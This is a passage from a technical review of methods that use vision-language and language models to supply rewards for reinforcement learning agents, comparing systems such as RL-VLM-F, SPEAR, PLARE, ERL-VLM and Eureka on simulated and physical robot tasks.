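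The Minecraft tasks are harder and leave more room for differences between methods. The policy receives only the game's image, without coordinates, and has 500 steps to finish. It always starts in the same grassy part of the same world, with the right equipment and the animal or spider nearby. The table shows success rates and the published spread between runs.

| Task | Dense reward | Sparse reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
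|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Milk a cow | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.32 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.38 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.58 ± 0.33 | 0.15 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |

VLM-AR3L was clearly better than the dense reward at milking and clearly worse at fighting the spider. On the other two tasks, shearing and hunting, the differences are too small to show which reward is better with three runs, but VLM-AR3L's results varied less from run to run.

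The design of the dense rewards helps explain this pattern. For milking and shearing, the dense reward gives 10 for success and 0.1 for each unit of distance the agent moves closer to the animal. In milking, it did no better than the sparse reward. VLM-AR3L's large advantage there is therefore over a weak dense reward, and a better-designed one might have done as well as VLM-AR3L. For the spider and hunting tasks, the dense reward also gives 1 point for each successful hit. Hits are direct evidence of progress that a still image may not show, and the dense reward had the highest average on both tasks.

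Chen and colleagues label the spread in their results as a standard error, but some results are 0.67 ± 0.47, and 0.47 is the standard deviation of two perfect runs and one complete failure. The standard error would be about 0.3. At least some of the Minecraft results must also come from a number of episodes other than five. An agent tested on five episodes can only score a multiple of 0.2, so three agents can't each have scored 0.95.

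RL-VLM-F did worse than the dense reward on three of the four Minecraft tasks, although it used the same judge as VLM-AR3L. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the absolute reward. They scored the same expert recording with reward models from after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. The absolute scores changed considerably, while the running total of the relative rewards changed shape less. An agent that relies on absolute scores may have to relearn which situations are good each time the reward model changes.

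The combination of the two rewards needed little tuning. The researchers used the same settings on all ten tasks, and changing the time between the current image and the earlier one it was compared with made little difference. Changing the weights of the two rewards hurt performance only when one weight was close to zero.

### Harder tests of the same method

Other researchers have found RL-VLM-F less reliable. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system on six Meta-World tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, apparently measured about halfway through training.

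| Task | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 11.3 | 87.0 |
| Close a drawer | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Press a button | 12.9 | 58.2 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| Close a door | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Open a window | 81.1 | 94.3 |
| Average | 65.3 | 88.2 |

RL-VLM-F opened the drawer every time in Chen and colleagues' experiments but only 11 percent of the time here. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since a mid-training result is much lower than the best checkpoint of a finished run. The gripper's starting position could also matter. An agent that starts at the handle soon produces images of a partly open drawer, while one that starts farther away may never touch it.

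SPEAR addresses this early phase. Wu and colleagues point out that the judge needs images of partial progress to compare, but the agent needs a useful reward before it can produce any. They first have the vision-language model write a simple reward program that uses only quantities a real robot could measure, such as distances between objects. The agent practices with this program until its return stops rising, while the judge labels its attempts. The agent then switches to the reward learned from those labels. For a while after the switch, random actions replace the agent's own during parts of some episodes to keep its behavior varied.

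SPEAR also avoids wasting queries on pairs that the judge can't tell apart. A small network predicts from two clips how likely the judge is to state a preference. The program multiplies this probability by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the answer, and sends the judge a varied selection of the highest-scoring pairs. The judge analyzes each clip separately before comparing them. Wu and colleagues found that, with RL-VLM-F's original prompt, the judge often favored whichever clip came second and confused details of the two.

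These results don't show how SPEAR compares with a hand-written reward. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) compares its own method with the hand-written dense and sparse rewards supplied with Meta-World and SoftGym. Its agents receive the sum of two rewards. A language model writes the first as code and revises it during training. A reward model learns the second from Gemini 2.0 Flash's comparisons of short videos. Each reward is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can dominate the other.

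CoRe's agents learned Sweep Into and a hammering task faster than agents with the dense reward and ended up at least as good. They learned to push the ball and open the drawer slightly more slowly, but reached the same level. They did better at straightening the rope than agents with the dense reward. These results come from three runs per task. The policy again received the simulator's measurements, while the judge received images without the robot arm. The judge also received a picture of the finished task, unlike RL-VLM-F's judge.

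*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge more information about movement by drawing the gripper's path onto the last image of each episode, as a line that darkens from start to finish. Two episodes can end in nearly the same position even if one robot moved straight there and the other wandered. With the path drawn in, GPT-4o judged such pairs correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without it. The robot was visible in these images and started in a random position, sometimes outside the picture, so the conditions were less favorable than in the original RL-VLM-F experiments.

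VARP also adds a term to the reward model's loss that falls when the agent's current behavior earns more reward. Singh and colleagues call this "agent preference", but it uses no labels from a person or a model. They say that it keeps the reward tied to behavior that works. As written, though, the term raises the reward for whatever the agent is doing, so too much weight on it could reinforce bad behavior.

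With both changes, success rates for opening the drawer, pushing the ball and Sweep Into rose from below 50 percent to around 80 percent. Agents trained with true-reward labels still did better. The researchers tested the extra term separately only with true-reward labels, so it isn't clear how much it contributes when the labels come from a model.

### Combining human and model labels

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefVLM, a system that sends only doubtful pairs of clips to a person, who can correct the judge. The judge is LIV, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. PrefVLM adds up LIV's scores over each 50-step clip and selects the clip with the higher total, so LIV never compares two images directly.

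The program then checks each label against the prediction of the reward model:

- If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, it reverses the label.
- A person labels some of the pairs in between, up to a fixed budget.

The person's answers train the reward model and adjust LIV to the task. LIV also learns to predict which action the robot took between two consecutive images. Without this prediction training, the agents' success rate rose at first and later fell, because the human labels were for early, clumsy behavior that the agents no longer showed.

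On five Meta-World tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels did as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. PEBBLE is a widely used system that learns from human comparisons alone. When LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, 500 labels were enough. Five runs on five tasks would have taken 25,000 human labels, so the labels probably came from a program that makes fewer mistakes than real people, as is common in this research.

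LIV's labels alone did not produce useful agents, and the filter didn't help without human labels. This result reflects a fairly weak judge, since RL-VLM-F succeeded on similar tasks without any human labels. A stronger judge should leave fewer pairs for people to label. But the filter may still miss the judge's systematic errors, because the reward model learns mostly from the judge and can come to share those errors, in which case the two agree and nobody checks the label.

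People can also choose between complete rewards. In *CLIFT* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, a vision-language model generates several candidate rewards for recorded attempts. A small set of human comparisons determines which candidates to keep, and a single reward model for all tasks then learns from those kept. The human comparisons are needed because a vision-language model without further training tends to reward apparent progress and miss failures of execution. Because the tasks share one reward model, the human labels for each task also benefit the others.

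### Learning from recordings

So far the agents have practiced while the judge labeled their attempts. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, without practicing during training. This suits physical robots, because their practice is slow and can be dangerous, but somebody has to add a reward to every recorded step.

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses RL-VLM-F to add rewards to recorded data. A vision language model compares pairs of recorded images, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores every step. The policy learns with implicit Q-learning, which estimates each recorded action's advantage, or how much better it was than the usual outcome in that situation. The policy imitates each action with a weight of exp(β × advantage), where β sets how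 strongly it favors high-advantage actions.

The researchers first tested this in simulation, where they could compare it with the hand-written reward. The most demanding test used recordings of random actions. They also gave some agents the same reward at every step for comparison. The first two rows show success rates, and the last two show returns, where higher is better.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Judge's reward | Same reward every step |
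|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Straighten a rope | 20.9 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| Balance a pole | −94 | −213 | −2,538 |

The judge's reward did much better than a constant reward but worse than the hand-written one on every task. With recordings of an expert, all three rewards gave similar results. On the drawer task, for instance, the success rates were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. If nearly every recorded action is good, an agent can imitate all of them and hardly needs a reward. Offline results therefore help evaluate the judge only when the recordings contain plenty of bad behavior.

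Venkataraman and colleagues also replaced the judge's labels with labels from the true reward and reversed some of them. With random recordings of the drawer task, the success rate was 0.99 when a quarter of the labels were wrong, 0.51 when half were wrong, and 0 when three quarters were wrong. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, yet agents still opened the drawer about half the time, so a moderate success rate on this task doesn't prove that the reward reflects the goal.

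Real judges make more mistakes on pairs of similar images, so the researchers also concentrated the wrong labels in those pairs. The effect varied a lot by task. With random recordings, agents never opened the drawer, but they straightened the rope almost as well as when a quarter of the labels were wrong at random.

### Training the policy without a reward model

A reward model can add its own errors to the judge's. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes PLARE, a system that trains a policy without a reward model. Gemini compares two clips, each represented by its first, middle and last image, and the policy learns directly from Gemini's labels through contrastive preference learning.

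The method puts the policy where the reward model would be in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each clip σ receives a score based on how likely the policy would have been to take the recorded actions:

score(σ) = α × Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and α is a scaling factor. Suppose α is 0.1, there is no discounting, and the first clip's log probabilities add up to 10 more than the second's. The scores then differ by 1, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 0.731, as in the earlier example with rewards. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected clip. The full method adds another factor that can reduce the weight of the rejected clip.

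Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on 2,500 recorded episodes per Meta-World task, about half of them successful. The judge labeled 10,000 pairs, which took about ten hours. PLARE and RL-VLM-F used the same labels. The imitation agent used no labels and copied all recorded actions. Success rates are in percent.

| Task | PLARE | RL-VLM-F | Imitation | PLARE's method with true-reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
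| Open a drawer | 84.9 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 65.5 | 65.1 | 49.3 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate | 58.7 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 57.0 |
| Open a door | 70.9 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| Average | 70.0 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 78.3 |

The judge's labels were clearly useful even though 20 to 30 percent of them were wrong, but correct labels added another 8 points on average. The gap was largest on Sweep Into, where the judge's labels had beaten true-reward labels in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. This experiment differs from theirs in many ways, including that it used clips instead of single images and recordings instead of practice. Still, the advantage of the judge's labels in the earlier work doesn't seem to be a general property of the task.

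The comparison with RL-VLM-F is slightly biased toward PLARE. Luu and colleagues tried several values of PLARE's dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and reported the result with the best value for each task. RL-VLM-F might also have improved with tuning. With the same dropout on all four tasks, PLARE would still have averaged 68.7 percent. Leaving out pairs for which the judge gave no preference helped on every task. It helped most on sliding the plate, where these were more than a third of the pairs.

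PLARE also trains a policy faster, taking 0.4 hours compared with 1.3 for RL-VLM-F. But it produces no separate reward that researchers could plot over an episode to see where it goes wrong, or use to score new attempts if the robot continues to practice.

### Physical robots

On physical robots, the usual baseline, a hand-written reward, is often impossible to build. Venkataraman and colleagues applied their offline system to a robot that pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. A hand-written reward for this task would have to track key points on the sleeve, which a camera can't locate reliably while the fabric folds and covers itself.

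The recordings came from an earlier study in which the robot had dressed real people. They contained 485 attempts with 26,158 steps. Some attempts failed because the robot's earlier policy had been trained in simulation and didn't transfer perfectly. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. The reward model and the new policy learned from point clouds of the sleeve, the arm and the gripper. A point cloud is a set of points in space measured by a depth camera.

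The researchers compared their policy with 3D diffusion policy, a leading method that imitates recorded actions and needs no reward. For safety and consistency, they tested both policies on a manikin and a second robot arm, the ViperX 300 S, instead of people. Each policy had 15 trials on each arm, five with each of three garments. A trial ended after 60 steps or when the force on the gripper exceeded 7 newtons. The researchers then measured the fraction of the arm that the sleeve covered.

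Both policies covered about 90 percent of the manikin's arm. On the ViperX arm, which is shaped very differently from a human arm, the policy trained with the judge's reward covered 83 percent and the imitation policy covered 32 percent. The imitation policy kept pushing forward even where the forearm pointed in another direction, and the garment got stuck.

This is a large difference, but the reward may not explain all of it, because one policy learned by offline reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. In simulation, Venkataraman and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from that of the learning algorithm by giving some agents a constant reward, and those agents often did well when the recordings were good. The team did not repeat that test on the real robot, so part of the improvement there may come from the algorithm.

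The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes that would not arise in a simulator with an invisible robot. From some camera angles, it missed that the robot was still holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed. It once described a clothes hanger that wasn't there. Early in an attempt, the sleeve had often moved too little for GPT-4o to detect any progress, so the researchers only compared images that were at least a minimum number of steps apart.

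Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on a real robot arm with two simpler tasks, picking up a banana and opening a drawer. A person steered the robot through 100 recorded episodes, about 60 percent of which were successful, and Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of clips. The policy used camera images and the robot's own position, but not the objects' coordinates. PLARE succeeded most often on both tasks, and RL-VLM-F also produced working policies. Each policy had only ten trials, and people judged whether each trial succeeded.

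A hand-written reward would have been possible here with some effort, since a tracking system can locate a banana or a drawer handle. The researchers instead compared PLARE with other ways of using a vision-language model. Experiments on hardware usually have a trustworthy final score, because a person can quickly judge whether a finished attempt succeeded, but they usually lack a dense reward for training a competing agent.

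Learning from recordings also doesn't test whether a judge can guide a robot that is still practicing. SPEAR tests this on Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, which Wu and colleagues report learned three manipulation tasks entirely through practice on the real machine. Ni and colleagues also tested CoRe on five real-world tasks. When no one can write a reward by hand, the most informative baseline may be a person who rewards the robot directly, as in the small trials by Lee and colleagues.

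## Judging one observation at a time, or writing the reward as code

A pretrained model can produce a reward by judging each observation or episode on its own, or by writing the reward as a program, instead of comparing two observations. Researchers tried both approaches in 2023, around the time of Motif, and neither is clearly worse than comparison.

### A yes or no for each episode

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to judge games that a program had turned into text. The prompt contained a description of the game, the user's objective, the latest episode, and the question of whether the episode met the objective. Another program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Users could state the objective in a phrase or give a few labeled examples, which helps with goals that are hard to define, such as negotiating in a "versatile" way.

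Kwon and colleagues ran tests in three kinds of games. In the Ultimatum Game, the agent accepts or rejects another player's proposal for splitting a sum of money. In the matrix games, two players each choose one action, and the objective was a concept such as maximizing total welfare. In the third game, the agent negotiates over books, hats and balls for as many as 100 steps, and it had to adopt a style such as stubborn or competitive. The researchers also wrote each objective as code, so they could check GPT-3's answers and train other agents on the hand-written reward.

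| Game | Correct judgments | Accuracy of agents trained on the judgments | Accuracy of agents trained on the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents were much more accurate than GPT-3, their judge. GPT-3 got no credit if it named even one wrong outcome, while an agent only had to learn one correct outcome.

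The method also worked for objectives that nobody had written as code. Ten people each chose a negotiating style and labeled three example negotiations with a short explanation. They then rated how well agents trained from their examples matched the style. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed.

This reward is as sparse as a success check. That does little harm in the Ultimatum Game, where the agent has only two choices, but it would be a problem in a task like Sweep Into. Kwon and colleagues list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation and suggest using the model's probabilities for its answers instead.

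### Similarity to a description

A similarity reward gives every observation a graded score without asking the model a question. Most versions use CLIP, which has two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same with text. During training on captioned images, the networks learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, start with the simplest version. If s is the embedding of the current image and g is the embedding of the goal text, both scaled to length 1, the reward is their cosine similarity:

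r = s · g

Much of an image's embedding has nothing to do with the goal, since it also reflects things like the background. The researchers therefore offer a second version with a baseline text that describes the ordinary situation. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let b be the embedding of the baseline text, and p the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The reward is then:

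r = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

With α = 0, this equals s · g again. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from b to g counts, so changes unrelated to the difference between the two texts have no effect. That difference may not capture everything relevant, and most values of α between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

In their main experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to take eight poses, most of which had no hand-written reward. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes of each and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100 percent for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64 percent for hands on hips, and zero for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this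 robot because its feet are round. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and CLIP may not have distinguished the two. These agents learned from the goal text alone, without the baseline.

The results depended on how realistic the images looked. The robot knelt in 36 percent of episodes with the simulator's original colors, 91 percent after the researchers changed the colors, and 100 percent after they also moved the camera. In MountainCar, a standard control task, agents learned to drive a car up a hill only when the car and hill had realistic textures.

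Model size mattered even more. The robot knelt successfully every time when trained with rewards from the largest of four CLIP models, and never when trained with rewards from the other three. Yet the quality of the reward improved smoothly with model size. The researchers measured quality by the EPIC distance, which here shrinks as the reward correlates more closely with human labels of which images show the goal. A reward can therefore improve without any visible effect on the agent.

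Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the image with the current goal l and with a fixed set of other goals, and use a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities:

p(l) = exp(s · g_l / τ) / Σ exp(s · g_k / τ)

The sum covers all the goals k, including l. The agent receives 1 if p(l) is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the current goal and 0.25 to each of two others. The probability of the current goal is 0.45 if τ is 0.1, and 0.99 if τ is 0.01.

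This method also uses comparison, but it compares how well several goals match one image instead of how well two images match one goal. An image that resembles all the descriptions equally gets no reward, however high the similarity. The drawback is that someone has to supply a suitable list of other goals.

Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind tested the reward in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and in AndroidEnv, where it opens apps on a simulated phone. As agents earned more of CLIP's reward, they also earned more of the true reward. A gap between the two remained, but the team saw no reward hacking during training. In Playhouse, the team compared models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents. On the phone tasks, descriptions such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" worked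 better than instructions such as "Open Gmail", probably because CLIP learned from captions. The experiments don't show how these agents compare with agents trained on the true reward.

Similarity rewards have done worse on robot manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' seven-task experiment, agents rewarded by CLIP or by BLIP-2, another model that matches images and text, solved only the pole-balancing task.

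A similarity reward may still be useful as an addition to a hand-written one. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, add one to a dense reward. Their score for an image is:

Φ = 0.7 × similarity to the goal text − 0.3 × similarity to the episode's first image

The second term rewards the agent for changing the scene. A bonus meant to help the agent finish the task grows along an S-shaped curve as Φ approaches a threshold. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target, agents trained with both rewards learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with the dense reward alone.

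The bonus may have contributed little to this result. Its default threshold is 0.7, but Φ reaches 0.7 only if the image matches the goal text perfectly and has nothing in common with the first image. The bonus also isn't a discounted change in a potential, so the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved doesn't cover it.

The main advantage of similarity over a model that writes text is speed. CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image, while captioning the image with a small vision-language model and comparing the caption with the goal took about 2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues checked both methods on 18 pairs of images from earlier and later stages of a task. CLIP's score rose in 13 pairs and the caption's score rose in 12, so the methods were about equally accurate. CLIP had trouble with small objects, such as a peg about 7 pixels long.

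### Scores from 0 to 1

CLIP can only measure how well an image matches a text, while a larger vision-language model can first analyze the image. Wang and colleagues tested whether such a model could score images one at a time. The vision-language model described each image and then gave it a score between 0 and 1, and a reward model learned to predict these scores. They used the same vision-language model, number of queries and reward model architecture as for comparisons. Comparisons produced better agents on all seven tasks.

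In the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores predicted 0 throughout an episode in which an expert opened the drawer. The researchers think the judge had scored most training images 0, so the model could keep its error small by always predicting 0. Comparing two images that both scored 0 can still provide information if the drawer is slightly open in one of them.

The prompt may have contributed to the problem. It defined 1 as reaching the goal but left intermediate scores such as 0.3 and 0.5 undefined, so a judge that gave 0 to every unfinished attempt would have followed the instructions reasonably well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this scoring prompt than against judging images one at a time.

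### Ratings

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with ERL-VLM, a system from the group that built PLARE. Its judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gives ratings from a few named categories, usually "bad", "average" and "good". In the Meta-World experiments, each rating was for a single image, although the paper describes the ratings as being of whole trajectories. The judge saw sequences of images, along with the agent's actions, only in ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks.

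To learn from ratings, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each sequence and rescales the totals in a training batch so that they run from 0 to 1. It then divides this range with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, and so on up to 1. It places them so that the predicted number of sequences in each category matches the judge's ratings. If R is a sequence's rescaled total, the predicted probability of category i is proportional to:

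exp(−(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only for the category whose two boundaries R lies between, so that category gets the highest probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judge's ratings more likely.

This fails when a batch contains only one category, which is common early in training, when nearly every attempt is bad. Luu and colleagues therefore include every category in each batch and give rare categories more weight. They also replace cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. The original rating method did clearly worse without these changes, and the new loss helped the most.

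With the changes, ERL-VLM did better than RL-VLM-F and the similarity rewards on six of seven groups of tasks (three from Meta-World and four from ALFRED). On the seventh, opening a drawer, RL-VLM-F's comparisons did about as well. In ALFRED, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. ERL-VLM also did better than the hand-written sparse reward at picking up objects and putting them in the right place.

The researchers also tested ERL-VLM on a physical robot arm that learned from 50 recorded demonstrations per task. The arm opened a drawer in 60 percent of trials with the learned reward, 37 percent with a sparse reward and 23 percent when it only imitated the demonstrations.

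### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is how much information each answer gives. Suppose a judge rates 100 images and calls 60 bad, 30 average and 10 good. These ratings order 2,700 pairs, because every good image ranks above every average or bad one, and every average image ranks above every bad one. In contrast, 100 comparisons can order at most 100 pairs directly. But if the judge calls all 100 images bad, the ratings don't order any pairs, while comparisons still can. Ratings should therefore work well when the agent's attempts range from failure to success, and comparisons should work well when every attempt fails but some come closer to success than others.

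The two studies fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues' scores failed on the drawer task because nearly all of them were the same. In ALFRED, Luu and colleagues added three human demonstrations of each task to the agent's experience before training and used about 1,000 of their 1,500 queries on this early data, so the judge was given successful attempts from the start. RL-VLM-F had the same demonstrations, but it was trained only on which of two sequences was better.

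The query limit also favored ratings. Both systems had 1,500 queries for 20 ALFRED tasks, or 75 per task. RL-VLM-F got at most one preference label from each query, but ERL-VLM's prompt was written to get a separate rating for every step in the sequence. One published answer contains 12 ratings. RL-VLM-F may therefore have failed in ALFRED only because 75 comparisons are too few for tasks such as putting an egg in a refrigerator and taking it out again. In Meta-World, both systems had 10,000 queries, and the results were closer, at least on the drawer task.

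The systems also gave their judges different descriptions of the same tasks. For Sweep Into, RL-VLM-F described the goal in terms of the cube's distance from the hole, while ERL-VLM's goal was to "place the green cube so that it lies on the square hole". A judge can compare distances more easily than it can rate them, but it can easily rate whether a task is finished. Luu and colleagues used the same judge for both systems, but it was a newer model than the one that produced Wang and colleagues' scores.

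Luu and colleagues' results come from three runs per method. In their experiments, RL-VLM-F did worse on the ball task, and CLIP did better in Meta-World, than Wang and colleagues had reported. Details of the setup can evidently change how the methods rank.

The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because each tested a different alternative to comparison. Wang and colleagues used numeric scores without defined steps, while Luu and colleagues used a few named categories and a training method that corrects for imbalance. In NetHack, ONI's yes-or-no labels did about as well as comparisons, which also suggests that judging single observations can work if the question is clear.

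The best argument for comparison is that it needs no fixed scale, so a judge doesn't have to apply the same standard for "average" in every query and researchers don't have to choose the number of categories. Luu and colleagues found that two categories worked best for Sweep Into and three for opening the drawer, while four made the agents worse on both tasks. With two or four categories, the judge sometimes gave an open drawer a low rating. Even with the chosen categories, its ratings of expert episodes matched actual success or failure 90 percent of the time for Sweep Into, but only about 65 percent for the drawer and 67 percent for the ball.

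However, rating one image at a time uses half as many images as comparing two, and it avoids discarded ties and position bias.

A rating could also show the agent that it has finished the task, while a comparison only shows which of two observations is better. ERL-VLM makes little use of this advantage because it rescales the rewards in every batch. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine the constant, just as with the Bradley-Terry model.

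A fairer test would give every method the same judge, task descriptions and amount of computation. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues came closer by testing four methods on the same tasks.

### Having the model write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, have a language model write the kind of reward that people usually write by hand. The process has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define its variables, and writes 16 reward programs.
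2. The system trains an agent on each program that runs, and scores the agent with a fitness function, a separate measure of success.
3. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a record of how the fitness and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The system repeats this for five rounds and runs the whole search five times, so it can try up to 400 programs for one task.

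One published example is a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version rewarded the correct orientation but also added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand could earn more reward by staying away from the object. The revision fixed this by making the term shrink with distance. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the formula makes the penalty largest just above the speed limit and smaller at higher speeds. A person can find such a mistake by reading the code, which isn't possible with a reward model trained on preference labels.

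Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot, Eureka's rewards did better on 83 percent, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, and on 15 of 20 tasks that required two robot hands.

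The comparison with experts is biased in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its programs with the same fitness function that measured the final results, so it could search directly for whatever raised that score. Eureka needed this search because its first-round programs were worse on average than the experts' rewards. When GPT-4 received only the fitness values instead of the full training record, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

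On the tasks where the researchers tried it, starting Eureka from an expert's reward gave better results than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

Eureka needs more from the environment than a vision-language judge does. Its reward code must be able to read variables such as the object's position, and someone has to write the fitness function, which for opening a cabinet checks whether the door's position is above 0.39. Eureka replaces a hand-written dense reward but still depends on a hand-written measure of success. Its rewards, like others written as code, are also hard to apply to cloth, as Wang and colleagues point out.

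If there is no fitness function, a person can watch the agent and describe what to change. Ma and colleagues used this approach to teach a simulated humanoid to run. It ran a little more slowly than an agent trained with Eureka's best automatically selected reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

When the variables and a success check are available, code has clear advantages because it takes almost no computation to run at every step and can measure differences too small to see in an image. Searching for a good program takes much more computation, since every candidate requires training another agent. Hundreds of training runs are feasible in a fast simulator but hardly feasible on a physical robot, where RL-VLM-F is more practical because it improves the reward within a single run.

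## One comparison across four kinds of task

RL-VLM-F, ERL-VLM and Eureka used different tasks and models, so their results don't show which way of using a pretrained model works best in general. In a study first posted in October 2024, Motif's lead author Martin Klissarov and three coauthors tested four such approaches side by side. They also compared the most successful one with human-designed rewards.

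### Four rewards in four domains

The tasks come from four environments. MiniWob-Hard consists of five MiniWob web tasks, including tic-tac-toe and counting shapes, on which earlier methods had done poorly. The agents also play Wordle and NetHack, the latter with the same setup as in Motif. The three Meta-World tasks, which Wang and colleagues had used, are opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and Sweep Into.

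Llama 3 judged the text from the first three environments, and PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, judged the images from Meta-World. The researchers built four rewards for each domain:

- Comparisons: the judge labels pairs of observations, and a reward model learns from the labels.
- Scores: the judge gives a single observation a number from 0 to 5, which becomes the agent's reward.
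- Code: the model writes a program that computes the reward.
- Similarity: a small sentence encoder compares text observations with the goal text, and CLIP does the same for images.

The agents never received the environment's own reward. The researchers kept the learning algorithm's existing settings instead of tuning them for each method, and they averaged every result over ten runs, compared with three or five in most of the robot experiments.

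Comparisons were the only method that produced good agents in all four domains. Scores did almost as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind in NetHack. Code did well only where the program could read suitable variables, and similarity gave the worst results overall.

This ranking partly depends on how the researchers implemented the weaker methods. Zheng and colleagues showed that in NetHack, a similarity reward that shrinks for repeated messages can come close to Motif's results, and a network trained on yes-or-no labels can do about as well as one trained on comparisons. The study that produced the ranking gave scores directly to the agent, so part of the advantage of comparisons over scores may come from the reward model. *Discovering Temporal Structure* lists finding a simpler way to get the benefits of comparisons as an open problem, and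 cites Zheng and colleagues' experiments as a first answer.

Agents did about equally well whether the text model acting as judge was Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5. Having the judge write out an analysis before choosing also made no significant difference, though Wang and colleagues had found that a separate analysis helped on three of four image tasks. Klissarov and colleagues point to earlier evidence that written reasoning mainly helps with mathematical and symbolic problems, while these judgments rely more on general knowledge.

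A pretrained model could also choose the actions itself, without any reward. GPT-4o matched the trained agents on the web tasks this way but did poorly in the other three domains, even though it was stronger than the models that compared observations and received worked examples. One likely reason is that language models have trouble predicting what an action will do. Predictions of the next observation were right 65 percent of the time in MiniWob, 28 percent in Wordle and never in NetHack. Judging which of two situations is better seems to require less knowledge of the environment than acting in it.

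A language model can also be trained to act. In one set of runs, a language model trained on a large set of expert actions succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for an ordinary agent trained on the judge's reward. The language model needed about 350 times as much computation.

### The comparison with human-designed rewards

Agents trained on the judge's comparisons averaged 89.93 across the four domains, and agents trained on the human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. Each average combines success rates from three domains with the NetHack score, which the researchers express as a percentage of the highest score recorded.

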